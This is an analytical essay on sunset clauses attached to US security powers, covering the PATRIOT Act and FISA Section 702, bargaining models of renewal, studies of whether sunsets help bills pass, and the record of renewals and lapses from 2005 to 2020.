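# Sunset Clauses on National Security Powers and the Record of Their Renewal

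## Sunset clauses and the security powers that have carried them

A sunset clause ends a law or a legal power on a set date unless the legislature votes to continue it. Most statutes have no such date and stay in force until the legislature repeals them. But temporary statutes make up a significant part of the business of the United States Congress, according to *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007), and they have a long history in other countries too. The best-known American examples are the surveillance powers in several parts of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and in Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which Congress added in 2008.

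A renewal is a vote that moves a power's expiry date or makes the power permanent. Congress usually calls this a reauthorization. A clean extension is a renewal that changes only the date. A power lapses when its date passes without a renewal, however long the gap lasts. The fallback is what the government may still lawfully do without a renewal, which can be a slower or narrower version of the same activity. Many expiring laws also contain a savings clause, also called a transition or grandfather clause, which lets existing orders or investigations continue after the power expires.

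Repeal can also end a law, but it requires passing another one. In the United States, the president can veto that bill, and Congress then needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override the veto. *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) emphasizes this difference because presidents nearly always resist bills that shrink their own powers. In 2020, Congress passed a resolution to pull American forces out of any hostilities against Iran that it had not authorized, and President Trump vetoed it. A power with a sunset clause expires unless Congress renews it, so ending it doesn't require a bill that the president could veto.

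A review clause is weaker than a sunset clause because it requires only an inquiry or a report by some date, and the power continues whatever the reviewers find. Legislatures can also review security law without any clause. University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* mentions committee inquiries and questions to ministers among the British Parliament's ways of reviewing counter-terrorism law. Expiry and review can also be combined, as in the many American states that set an end date for a regulatory board and have staff or auditors study it first and recommend whether to keep it, change it or let it expire. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that works with parliaments abroad, says in *Sunset clauses and post legislative scrutiny* that an expiry date in emergency law is an effective safeguard only if legislators draft it well and carry out a substantive review alongside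 it.

Funding also expires, and far more often. Congress funds most agencies one year at a time, and an agency without an appropriation generally has to stop spending. It keeps its legal powers, though, and can use them again as soon as the money arrives. After a sunset, an agency may have the staff, equipment and a full budget but no authority to run the program.

### Why legislators attach an end date

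Legislatures tend to grant security powers in a crisis, before anyone can know how agencies will use them or whether they will help. The PATRIOT Act is the standard case. In *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions*, a study for the research arm of Congress, Liu (2021) writes that the new powers immediately raised worries about the balance between security and civil liberties, and that Congress put end dates on some of the most controversial ones "perhaps" for that reason. An end date gave doubters a second vote later, when there would be some evidence to consider. Similarly, the UK Parliament's glossary entry *Sunset clause* says the purpose is to give Parliament the chance to decide on a law's merits again after a fixed period.

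Lauenroth argues that security powers tend to grow and persist for four reasons that reinforce one another. Judges defer to the executive on security. Members of Congress avoid votes that might make them look like risk-takers. Presidents interpret their powers broadly and guard them. Secrecy keeps legislators from learning what agencies do with the authority. Lauenroth thinks a sunset eases all of these problems except judicial deference, because it makes expiry the default. The executive then has to convince Congress by a known date that the power should continue. An administration that expects to face that vote has a reason to use the power with restraint and to be open about it.

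Lauenroth's evidence that omitting a sunset clause does harm comes from war powers. In September 2001 Congress authorized military force, with no end date, against those responsible for the September 11 attacks and those who harbored them. It had rejected broader wording from the White House, and several members said in the debate that the limits on the target were restraint enough, or that Congress could revise the authorization later. Presidents of both parties later invoked it nearly forty times, for operations in countries including Somalia, Yemen, Libya and Niger, and against groups that did not exist in 2001. Congress never managed to revise it, even to cover the campaign against the Islamic State, which most members supported.

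This case shows what can happen without a sunset, but a sunset might not have changed the results, since Congress could have renewed the authorization every few years in the same words. Scholars also disagree about the general benefit of sunsets. Kysar (2011) argues that they do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility, which is much of what their supporters promise.

### FISA and the individual order

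The expiring powers departed from the ordinary rule for government searches. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches, and the government must generally get a warrant from a judge, on probable cause, before it searches. Probable cause means roughly a fair probability, based on specific evidence. The Supreme Court applied the warrant rule to wiretaps in criminal cases in 1967. In 1972 it ruled that national security did not justify wiretapping domestic organizations without a warrant, but it indicated that the rule might differ for foreign powers and their agents. It has never settled that question.

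Congress addressed that gap by passing FISA in 1978, after a Senate investigation, the Church Committee, found that the executive branch had for years spied on people inside the country because of their political views. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) explains that under FISA the government may conduct electronic surveillance inside the United States for foreign intelligence, but it needs a court order for each target. To get one, it must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, and that the target is using, or is about to use, the phone line or other facility the government wants to monitor. "Foreign power" includes foreign governments and groups engaged in international terrorism.

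The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA Court, rules on these applications. It sits largely in secret and normally hears only the government's side. An application must identify or describe the target, set out the supporting facts under oath, and propose rules for limiting what agencies keep and share about Americans. If the court refuses, the government can appeal to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review.

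### What each expiring power allowed

Section 206 of the PATRIOT Act dealt with targets who keep changing phones. Previously, a FISA order had to identify the location or facility to be wiretapped, and it could compel help only from a company or landlord it specified. A target could therefore evade surveillance by switching carriers faster than the government could get new orders. Section 206 let the FISA Court issue a roving wiretap, an order that follows the person. If the court found, on specific facts, that the target's actions might thwart efforts to identify the right company, the order could direct unnamed "other persons" to assist. Congress later required the government to tell the court, normally within ten days, when it began monitoring a new facility. Criminal investigators had been able to use roving wiretaps since 1986, but on stricter terms, as Liu explains. They must definitively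 identify the target and, as a rule, later notify the people they monitored. FISA accepted a specific description of an unidentified target and required no notice.

Section 215 was the business records power. Before 2001 the government could use FISA to demand records from only four kinds of business: common carriers (such as airlines), hotels and similar lodgings, storage facilities, and vehicle rental firms. It needed specific facts giving reason to believe that the records concerned a foreign power or its agent. Section 215 replaced the list with "any tangible things", and at first the government only had to state that it sought the records for a foreign intelligence, terrorism or espionage investigation. From 2005 it had to show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to such an investigation. Recipients of an order generally could not reveal it. The government interpreted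 "relevant" broadly, and from 2006 it used Section 215 orders to collect Americans' telephone records in bulk, logging who called whom, when and for how long. The public learned of this in 2013 from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA).

Congress enacted the "lone wolf" provision in a separate 2004 law, in response to one case. In August 2001 FBI agents detained Zacarias Moussaoui, a French national, on an immigration charge and suspected him of planning an attack with airliners. They wanted to search his laptop, but the bureau concluded that it could not show he was working for an identifiable foreign group, as FISA required, and never applied for an order. The 2004 provision let the government treat anyone engaged in international terrorism as an agent of a foreign power without linking the person to a group, so long as the person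 was not a citizen or permanent resident. Critics argued that agents could lawfully have searched the laptop under the existing rules. The Justice Department acknowledged in September 2009 that it had not yet relied on the provision in any investigation, and Congress kept extending it. A similar provision, which covers foreigners involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction and also requires no tie to a foreign power, has no sunset.

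Section 702 was a bigger departure because it eliminated individual court orders for a whole class of targets. After 2001, the Bush administration had collected international communications in bulk outside FISA because it considered the statute's procedures too burdensome. When the program came to light in 2005, the administration took it to the FISA Court. The court at first approved the surveillance as a program, but in 2007 it insisted on deciding probable cause for each target itself. The administration told Congress that this left an intelligence gap. Congress responded by passing the Protect America Act, a stopgap set to expire after 180 days, and then Section 702.

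It worked in yearly cycles. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote a certification, a document setting out how agencies would choose targets, limit what they kept about Americans, and search what they had collected. The FISA Court reviewed the certification and could approve it for up to one year. Agencies then picked individual targets without a judge reviewing each one. Targets had to be foreigners whom the agencies reasonably believed to be outside the United States. To get the messages, the government sent directives to American communications companies, which had to help or challenge the directive before the FISA Court. The government went through American companies because so much of the world's traffic passes through their systems.

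Section 702 forbade agencies to target Americans, but they still collected Americans' messages. If a foreign target emails someone in Ohio, the agency that collects the target's email gets both sides of the exchange. The government calls this incidental collection. *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026), published by EPIC, a privacy group that lobbies on the law, puts "incidentally" in quotation marks. Analysts could then search the collected messages for information about a particular American, generally without a warrant. These searches are known as U.S.-person queries, and most of the argument over renewal has been about them.

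Michigan Public (2026) reported that agencies used the program each year to collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners, and that by the government's count more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing drew on it. The government was seeking renewal, and its figure measures how often the material appears in the briefing. It may overstate how much would be missing without the program, because agencies could have obtained some of the material by other means.

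Without Section 215, the government is back to the four kinds of business and the older standard of proof. Without Section 702, it would generally have to seek a FISA order for each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. Many foreigners of interest to intelligence agencies would not meet the test for an agent of a foreign power.

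### The burden of proof and the record of renewal

In theory, the government has to justify these powers again at every deadline or lose them. Yet Congress postponed the expiry of the PATRIOT Act provisions at least eight times between 2005 and 2019, and it kept renewing Section 702 until 2026, once a few hours late. One explanation is that the government kept proving its case. Another is that the burden of proof never really shifted to the government, because members who vote to end a security power risk being blamed for the next attack, and much of the evidence that would settle the matter is secret. The answer matters beyond surveillance because a government program to build advanced AI, justified by national security and partly classified, would come up for renewal under the same conditions.

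The common claim that Congress almost always renews expiring security powers was fair at the start of 2020. But the roving wiretap, business records and lone wolf provisions lapsed on 15 March 2020, and Congress did not bring them back. Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 and was still expired on 20 November, when Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that existing court orders allowed collection to continue until 17 March 2027.

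Supporters of Section 702 were still trying to renew it. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) described a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defense authorization, a "must-pass" bill of the kind often used to enact other measures. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a defender of Section 702, wanted the vote before the newly elected Congress took over in January. He expected that anything passed after that would be "a very different 702".

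## How an expiry date changes the bargaining over a power

Himes wanted an early vote because the terms of a renewal depend on who writes the bill and on what happens if it fails. But an expiry date starts to affect the bargaining long before any renewal, when legislators are deciding whether to create the power.

### Winning votes for the original law

A legislator who dislikes a bill has less to fear from it if it will expire. Any harm may last only a few years, and a stalemate at the second vote favors opponents because the law then lapses. In return, supporters have to win again later. *Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) draws on Gersen's account of why this trade helps a bill pass. Sponsors bear part of the political burden now and part at renewal, and people tend to give future burdens less weight. The paper also quotes the journalist Chris Mooney, who thought the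 Bush administration might have preferred a PATRIOT Act without sunsets, but that including them helped get it through Congress.

Legislators also bargain over the length of the term. In December 2005, when Congress was working on the first long renewal of the PATRIOT Act, a Senate negotiator described the negotiations in a floor speech (Congressional Record, 2005). The House bill had a ten-year sunset for the most controversial provisions, and the Senate bill had a four-year one. The House offered seven years, but the Senate refused, got help from the White House, and ended up with four.

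Berman (2013), in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, argues that a sunset clause is a bad bargain for anyone worried about civil liberties. Legislators who might have resisted an overzealous law accept it because they expect to reconsider it in a calmer time. The reconsideration then fails to correct the law, so the sunset entrenches the mistakes it was meant to prevent. Berman attributes this failure to supporters' inaccurate assumptions about how the world will change before the expiry date, and to their overlooking how far the president dominates counterterrorism policy. Berman therefore advises citizens and legislators to reject the claim that sunsets effectively address their concerns.

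The optimistic view that Berman attacks is as old as the US Constitution, which limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit in the *Federalist Papers*, arguing that legislators would have to debate the army afresh and vote on it in front of their constituents, and that the opposition would use each vote to alert the public. He also seems to have thought that a coalition behind a bad policy would find it harder to survive a series of votes than to win a single one. Gersen calls this plausible but "by no means obviously correct", because temporary laws may be easier to pass initially and may get less scrutiny at renewal. Berman claims, in effect, that both happen in counterterrorism law.

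Suppose a power lasts four years, each renewal adds four more, and the chance of renewal is r every time. The power will then last 4/(1 − r) years on average, which is eight years if r is 0.5 and forty if r is 0.9. A doubtful legislator who votes for the law expecting even odds of renewal, when the real odds are nine in ten, has accepted a power that will last on average five times as long as expected. But a legislator who judges the odds correctly may still find the trade worthwhile if the alternative is a permanent law. So Berman's paradox requires that the promise of expiry change some votes, and that the legislators who cast them overrate the chance of expiry or of serious revision.

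### Testing whether a sunset helps a bill pass

Fagan and Bilgel (2015), in *Sunsets and federal lawmaking*, tried to measure how an expiry date affects votes, using a random sample of 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress (2007 to 2009). According to Underhill and Ayres, about 31 percent of these bills had a time limit of some kind. About 13 percent of the time-limited bills passed, compared with 5 percent of the permanent ones.

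That gap doesn't show that time limits helped. The raw figures would understate the benefit if sponsors add sunsets to bills that are in trouble, and overstate it if sunsets are more common in bills that Congress tends to pass anyway, such as routine extensions of existing programs. Sponsors also use sunsets for reasons that have little to do with winning over doubters. The expiry dates in the 2017 tax cuts, for instance, reduced the law's projected ten-year cost from $2.2 trillion to $1.5 trillion.

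To separate cause from selection, Fagan and Bilgel used an instrumental variable, which here had to be something that affects whether a legislator puts a sunset in a bill but has no other connection with whether the bill passes. They chose the legislator's number of children. If legislators with larger families use sunsets at a different rate, and their bills also pass at a different rate, the method attributes the difference in passage to the sunsets. Fagan and Bilgel estimated the choice of a sunset and the passage of the bill together, using recursive bivariate probit. They report that including a sunset had an average effect on passage of sixty percent, and of about twenty percent for bills that already included one.

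It is unclear from the abstract what the sixty percent is a percentage of. If the figure means percentage points, adding a sunset would raise an ordinary permanent bill's chance of passing from 5 percent to 65 percent, which is very hard to believe of the 110th Congress. Roll Call's *Members Offered Many Bills but Passed Few* (2008) counted nearly 14,000 pieces of legislation introduced in that Congress. About 3.3 percent became law, and almost a third of those laws only renamed a federal building. The twenty percent figure is even harder to read as percentage points. It most naturally compares the bills that had a sunset with how those same bills would have done without one, and only 13 percent of them passed, so the sunset can't have added twenty points.

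The numbers are more believable as proportional increases. A sixty percent increase on 5 percent gives 8 percent. If sunsets raised the passage rate of the bills that had them by a fifth, to 13 percent, those bills would have passed about 11 percent of the time without them. On this reading, the sunset's effect is fairly small, and most of the raw gap comes from the kinds of bills that carry sunsets. Underhill and Ayres read the twenty percent differently, as the effect of adding another sunset to a bill that already has one. The sixty percent figure doesn't settle the question by itself, because the size of the effect depends heavily on whether the figure is a proportional increase or a rise in percentage points.

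The instrument is also open to doubt, because family size varies with age, religion and party, and each of these could affect a bill's chances by some route other than a sunset. Older members, for example, are more likely to have the seniority and committee positions that help a sponsor get a bill through. Fagan's doctoral dissertation, *Temporary versus Permanent Legislation*, found that older lawmakers prefer permanent laws when the bill comes from certain committees. Age may therefore be connected with family size, the choice of a sunset and passage, which would make the instrument invalid unless the analysis fully accounts for age. The dissertation also used 1,025 bills from the 110th Congress to test a theory of why temporary laws are easier to pass, and reported only "qualified support" for it.

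Underhill and Ayres instead ran an experiment. In the fall of 2019, they recruited 1,639 American adults through MTurk, an Amazon website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read about one proposed law, chosen at random. The law addressed either drug overdose deaths or the health of people on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, and it came in a liberal, conservative or neutral version. The liberal overdose law legalized sites where people could use drugs with medical help at hand, the conservative one increased penalties for possession, and the neutral one paid for better training for people who respond to overdoses.

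The law's expiry terms also varied. Some participants read that the law had no expiry date, and others that it would expire in five years unless Congress renewed it. The rest read about a conditional sunset, under which the law would expire in five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. Participants then rated their support on a seven-point scale.

Underhill and Ayres had predicted that both kinds of sunset would raise support generally, but neither did. Both raised support for the conservative laws because liberals became more willing to back them. Conservatives did not become more willing to support liberal laws that had a sunset. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because one side compromises and the other does not.

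This result is suggestive at best. The difference between conservative and other laws was only marginally significant in the basic analysis, and became clearly significant after Underhill and Ayres controlled for participants' politics. They didn't correct for multiple tests, and they warn that the study was too small to give reliable results for liberals or conservatives separately. The participants also weren't legislators, who know from experience how often Congress renews laws, and opinions about Medicaid may not predict votes on wiretaps well. Participants who read about a sunset did think Congress was less likely to keep the law if it proved ineffective. Berman thinks that confidence in Congress is misplaced in counterterrorism law.

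Together, the two studies make it plausible that a sunset wins over some opponents of a bill, but neither shows how many votes it would win for a surveillance power in the weeks after an attack.

Lauenroth rejects the claim that sunsets make laws stronger. He argues that Congress tends to overreact to catastrophes and sometimes adds a sunset because members suspect they are overreacting. Strong laws and sunsets would then appear together even if the sunsets did not make the laws stronger. He cites the 2001 and 2002 authorizations of military force as evidence. Neither had a sunset, and in his view both caused serious problems.

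Those two cases show that Congress can pass an overbroad law without a sunset. That is consistent with Berman's *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions*, which claims that a sunset makes such laws easier to pass, and this matters most when there are enough doubters to threaten the bill. Only one member of the House voted against the 2001 authorization, so its supporters had no need to offer anyone an expiry date. A proper test would compare similar bills with and without a sunset in a closely divided legislature, and nobody on either side of this argument has produced such a comparison.

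### The votes needed to end a power

The case for sunsets is stronger once a law exists, because an expiry date changes how many votes it takes to end the law. In 1789, the first Congress debated whether a law on import duties should expire, and gave it an end date. Some members had thought this unnecessary because a later Congress could always repeal the law. Elbridge Gerry answered that without an end date, the president or a single house could block the repeal.

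If the president vetoes a bill to repeal a permanent power and every member votes, overriding the veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators. The president can therefore keep the power with the support of only 146 representatives or 34 senators. Congress once avoided the need for an override by writing laws that let one or both houses cancel an executive action without the president's signature. The Supreme Court struck down this device, the legislative veto, in 1983.

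When a power is about to expire, its opponents only need to block the renewal bill in one house. In the House, 218 votes against it are enough. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate on it, so 41 senators can stop the renewal. Lauenroth puts the number at 40, but 40 opponents would leave 60 supporters, enough to end debate.

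Lauenroth mostly welcomes this change but admits that it could be "somewhat problematic" to let such a small minority end a power. Congress regularly fails to pass even its funding bills on time, and he accepts that the lapse of an important security power could do far more damage than a shutdown that closes the national parks. He answers that a democracy should expect security laws to keep the support of a simple majority. That is a good answer when a majority of the House opposes renewal, but it doesn't work for the filibuster, which lets 41 senators end a power that majorities in both chambers want to keep.

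An expiry date also helps members of Congress who would rather change a power than end it. Lauenroth imagines the 2001 authorization of force coming up for renewal, and Congress passing a renewal that adds a ban on using it inside Iran. The president could not veto the ban alone, because the Supreme Court held in 1998 that presidents may not strike out parts of a bill. The president would have to accept the ban or lose the whole authorization, and Lauenroth thinks a rational president would accept it.

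Congress can use an expiry date to win restrictions on a power, but this leverage depends on its being ready to let the authorization end. A bill that renews the power with restrictions needs as many votes as any other bill. A president who thinks that members fear a lapse might also veto it, expecting them to send back an extension without the restrictions within days. Both sides can threaten to let the power lapse, and the side that fears a lapse less has the stronger position.

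Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets* gives the main benefit of an expiry date as making it hard for legislators to avoid debating a power. Congress settled the fight over bulk telephone records by law in 2015, two years after Snowden's leaks. Without a sunset, the article argues, the dispute would probably have lasted longer and Congress might have left the program in place. The case shows that an expiry date can prompt a correction, though legislators and the public had the unusual advantage of knowing from the leaks what the program did.

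### How the fallback affects the terms of renewal

In 1978, the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a simple model of this kind of bargaining, which they applied to local votes on school budgets. One person or group, the agenda setter, makes a take-it-or-leave-it proposal. Whoever has the deciding vote either accepts it or gets the fallback. The agenda setter knows this, so it asks for as much as that voter will accept.

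To apply the model to a surveillance power, suppose the power's strength is measured from 0 (no power) to 10. The legislator with the deciding vote prefers a strength of m = 4 and judges every other outcome by its distance from 4. The leadership controls which bill comes to a vote and wants P = 9. The fallback is q.

Start with a fallback of q = 0, so that the power disappears if no renewal passes. For the legislator, that is four steps from the ideal. A power of 8 is also four steps away, on the other side, and so is no worse. The legislator will therefore accept anything up to 8, and the leadership proposes 8. (At exactly 8 the legislator is indifferent, so in practice the leadership might have to offer a shade less.)

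Now suppose that a weaker version of the power would survive, at q = 2. This fallback is only two steps from the legislator's ideal, so the legislator will reject anything above 6. The leadership has to settle for 6. In general, when q is below m, the highest proposal that the legislator will accept is 2m − q, the point as far above m as the fallback is below it. The leadership proposes that, or its own ideal if that is lower:

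result = min(P, 2m − q)

| Fallback (q) | Strongest renewal the legislator accepts (2m − q) | Result when P = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The leadership's ideal makes no difference in these examples, but it would if the deciding legislator were more supportive of the power. With m = 5 and q = 0, the legislator would accept anything up to 10, so the leadership would propose its ideal of 9.

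The formula does not apply when the fallback is above m. If q is 7, for example, the legislator would like a weaker power but the leadership has no reason to propose one, so the power stays at 7. Likewise, a permanent power of strength 9 stays at 9 because the leadership never brings up a bill to weaken it.

A savings clause can remove reformers' leverage for a while. If it keeps the power running after the expiry date, the leadership gains nothing from a deal and can let the date pass. This happened with Section 702 in June 2026, and collection continued. Reformers regain their leverage only as that protection nears its end. A savings clause that covers only existing investigations protects the leadership less, because the power lapses for new ones.

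A sunset that looks harsher on paper can produce a smaller reform. Suppose Congress could attach a sunset to the permanent power of 9. If the sunset would eliminate the power, the deciding legislator gets a renewal at 8, an improvement of one step. If it would only cut the power back to 2, the legislator gets a renewal at 6, an improvement of three steps. The deciding legislator wants some power to exist and fears losing it completely nearly as much as the leadership does, so a drastic fallback favors renewal with little change.

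A legislator's vote depends on what they believe the fallback is. Without Section 215 or Section 702, the government still has its older, narrower powers, so the true fallback is above 0. But officials who want a renewal have good reason to describe it as close to 0. If the true fallback is 2 and they persuade the deciding legislator that it is 0, they get a power of 8 instead of 6. Legislators have difficulty checking that description because the evidence is secret, and fear of being blamed for an attack can make a fallback they would otherwise tolerate seem unacceptable.

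Some evidence from American states suggests that a believable threat of expiry makes a difference. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, concludes from a 2025 study with a coauthor that sunset laws are most effective when the threat is credible and renewal is "an active choice, not an automatic habit", and that otherwise the dates become symbolic. The study looked at state laws that put agencies and regulations up for review, so it is not direct evidence about surveillance. It found associations rather than proven effects, and the gains varied a good deal from state to state. But the model suggests that a credible threat would be harder to make with a security power, because a legislator who dreads a lapse cannot convincingly threaten to cause one.

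### Where real votes depart from the model

In practice, a renewal needs the consent of more than one decider. Suppose the deciding vote in the House belongs to a member who wants 4, and the sixtieth vote in the Senate belongs to a senator who wants 3. If the fallback is 0, the House member would accept up to 8 and the senator up to 6, so the leadership has to offer 6. The filibuster therefore helps reformers if the sixtieth senator is more skeptical than the deciding House member, and makes no difference if the senator is less skeptical.

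The leadership also doesn't always control the proposal. Several committees may write competing bills, and members may be able to offer amendments on the floor. If members could amend freely in the example, a majority could replace the leadership's 8 with something closer to 4. This is why much of the fighting over renewals is about procedure. Whether the leadership allows a vote on an amendment can matter as much as how many members support it.

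Renewal is rarely decided in a single vote. If a proposal fails, the leadership can make another, or pass a short extension and try again in a few months. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) analyzes an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals and fits each one to whatever the default has become. It proves that such a setter has "dictatorial power" under a condition, which it describes as widely satisfied, ensuring that some single proposal can improve on the current default. A legislature that votes by majority rule may then have little protection against the person who chooses what it votes on, even though its members can hold out for a better offer.

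That condition is easier to meet when a bill can cover several subjects. The example above has only one scale, so the leadership soon runs out of proposals that the deciding legislator will accept. In Congress, the leadership can add money for a member's district or put the renewal in a must-pass bill. Suppose again that the fallback is 2, so the legislator would normally reject anything above 6. The leadership now puts the renewal in the annual defense bill, and to the legislator, losing the rest of that bill is as bad as moving two more steps from the ideal. Rejecting the package is now as bad as an outcome four steps away, so the legislator will accept a renewal at 8. The leadership has undone the benefit of the milder fallback without changing the law on what happens after expiry.

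The model also assumes that the leadership knows what the deciding legislator will accept. If it does, and q is below m, the power never lapses, because there is always a renewal that the leadership prefers to the fallback and that the legislator will accept. Real powers do lapse, and one possible cause is misjudgment. If the leadership believes that the deciding legislator wants 4, it will propose 8 against a fallback of 0. If the legislator actually wants 3, he or she will accept at most 6, and the proposal fails. The power drops to 0, even though both sides would have preferred a renewal at 5. A power can also lapse because a savings clause means that waiting does little harm, because the two houses pass different bills and run out of time, or because the president refuses to sign the version that Congress can pass.

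## The PATRIOT Act deadlines, 2001 to 2020

Congress faced ten deadlines for the PATRIOT Act's expiring powers between the end of 2005 and March 2020. It renewed the powers on time eight times and about two days late once, but did not renew them at the last deadline.

| Deadline | Outcome | New date | Type of bill | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 Dec 2005 | Renewal | 3 Feb 2006 | Clean extension | House voice vote; Senate unanimous consent |
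| 3 Feb 2006 | Renewal | 10 Mar 2006 | Clean extension | House voice vote; Senate 95–1 |
| 10 Mar 2006 | Renewal | None for 14 provisions; 31 Dec 2009 for Sections 206 and 215 and lone wolf | Renewal with changes, plus a companion bill | Main bill: House 251–174, Senate 89–10. Companion: Senate 95–4, House 280–138 |
| 31 Dec 2009 | Renewal | 28 Feb 2010 | Clean extension inside a defense appropriations act | House 395–34; Senate 88–10 |
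| 28 Feb 2010 | Renewal | 28 Feb 2011 | Clean extension, using a Medicare bill as a shell | Senate voice vote; House 315–97 |
| 28 Feb 2011 | Renewal | 27 May 2011 | Clean extension | Senate 86–12; House 279–143 |
| 27 May 2011 | Renewal | 1 June 2015 | Clean extension, using a small business bill | Senate 72–23; House 250–153 |
| 1 June 2015 | Lapse, then renewal on 2 June | 15 Dec 2019 | Renewal with changes (USA FREEDOM Act) | Senate 67–32, after House passage on 13 May |
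| 15 Dec 2019 | Renewal | 15 Mar 2020 | Clean extension inside a stopgap funding bill | House 231–192, then Senate passage |
| 15 Mar 2020 | Lapse | None | Two versions of a renewal with changes | House 278–136; Senate 80–16 |

### What the 2001 clause covered

Section 224 of the PATRIOT Act set an end date of 31 December 2005 for Title II, the part of the law on surveillance, but exempted some of its provisions. *USA PATRIOT Act Sunset* (Doyle 2005) lists sixteen that remained temporary. In 2004 Congress passed the lone wolf provision with the same end date, so seventeen provisions faced the first deadline.

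Besides roving wiretaps and business records, the provisions due to expire covered wiretaps in terrorism and computer fraud cases, the sharing of wiretap information between agencies, voicemail, and nationwide search warrants for electronic evidence. A few limited the government. Section 223, for example, made officials answerable for certain privacy violations. If all the provisions had expired, that protection would have ended along with the new powers.

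Expiry would generally have restored the law as it stood before the PATRIOT Act, but it was sometimes hard to determine exactly what that would mean. In 2002 Congress added two crimes, bombing public places and financing terrorism, to a list of offenses that justify a wiretap. It put them in a paragraph that one of the temporary sections had created. Doyle concluded that on a plain reading the additions would expire too, although Congress may well have meant them to be permanent.

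By 2005 Congress had some evidence of how investigators used the powers, though little for some provisions. An official testified that investigators had used the new authority for terrorism wiretaps four times, in two cases, and the new authority for computer fraud wiretaps twice. One of the terrorism cases involved a Ku Klux Klan leader who tried to buy hand grenades to bomb abortion clinics. As Doyle pointed out, critics could reply that older law already allowed wiretaps in cases like these. Congress made both provisions permanent in 2006.

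### The winter of 2005 and the move to permanence

Both parties said they wanted to renew all sixteen provisions and disagreed only about the terms. In December 2005, negotiators from the two chambers agreed on a bill that made fourteen of them permanent, and the House passed it. In the Senate, four Republicans joined 43 Democrats in a filibuster, arguing that the bill did too little to protect civil liberties.

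The Senate then agreed to a six-month extension, but James Sensenbrenner, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, accepted only five weeks. The Los Angeles Times article *Patriot Act Extension Is Cut From 6 Months to 5 Weeks* reported that the House approved the shorter extension by voice vote in a nearly empty chamber, and that the Senate agreed hours later with one senator present. Sensenbrenner said six months would have let the Senate avoid the issue until the last week of June. Republican aides said he resented being left out of the negotiations.

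Sensenbrenner supported the law and hoped a short deadline would force the Senate to accept the December bill unchanged. The Democrats were also happy with a short deadline, but they expected it to force changes. Their prediction was more accurate. After another five-week extension, Senator John Sununu, one of the four Republicans in the filibuster, negotiated a companion bill that made three modest changes to the rules on secret demands for records. The Senate passed the companion on 1 March 2006 and the main bill the next day. The House passed the companion 280–138 on 7 March, using a fast procedure that needs a two-thirds majority. The Los Angeles Times' *House Narrowly Renews Patriot Act* reported that the close vote surprised senior Republican aides. President Bush signed both bills on 9 March, a day before the deadline.

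The USA PATRIOT Improvement and Reauthorization Act of 2005 made fourteen of the sixteen expiring PATRIOT Act provisions permanent and extended the other two, Sections 206 and 215, until 31 December 2009 (Yeh and Doyle, 2006). It also extended the lone wolf provision, which was not one of the sixteen, to the same date.

The senators behind the filibuster had enough votes to let every one of these powers lapse. They used that leverage to win safeguards, but Sununu's changes did not restore an end date for any of the fourteen. Congress gave up its future control over most of the powers at the first serious review, which could mean that the sunset failed. But a sunset can also work properly and end in permanence, if legislators look at a power again and remain satisfied with it. Many of the fourteen had never been very controversial. In 2001, Senator Patrick Leahy, a Democrat who later pressed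 for tighter limits on the remaining powers, had included the two wiretap provisions among the "sensible proposals that should not be controversial".

### Extensions without changes, 2009 to 2011

Congress ran out of time again in December 2009 and put a two-month extension of the surveillance powers in the annual defense appropriations act. The act passed 395–34 in the House and 88–10 in the Senate, but those votes are weak evidence of support for the powers, because voting against the extension also meant voting against the Pentagon's budget.

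The Judiciary Committees of both chambers had by then approved renewal bills that added oversight. Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, yet their leaders dropped those bills in February 2010 and passed a one-year extension without changes. EFF (2010), a digital rights group that opposed the extension, blamed Republican resistance, which had hardened after the shooting at Fort Hood and the attempt to bomb an airliner on Christmas Day. The Senate replaced the entire text of a House bill on Medicare payments with the extension. The bill contained nothing else, so the House vote of 315 to 97 is a fair measure of support, unlike the December vote.

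In February 2011 the new Republican majority in the House tried to extend the powers to December under a procedure that requires a two-thirds majority. Abrams (2011), in *House rejects extensions of Patriot Act provisions*, reported that the vote was 277 to 148, seven votes short of two-thirds. Six days later the House passed the bill 275 to 144 under ordinary rules, which require only a simple majority. The Senate then chose a shorter extension, to 27 May, and the House accepted it.

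In spring 2011, Republican leaders wanted to make the three powers permanent. The Los Angeles Times' *Patriot Act provisions extended just in time* (2011) described the extension to June 2015 as a compromise with those leaders. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, held up the bill in a dispute over amendments, though passage was never in doubt, according to Roll Call's *Patriot Act reauthorization makes deadline* (2011). The White House announced shortly before midnight on 26 May that President Obama had signed it.

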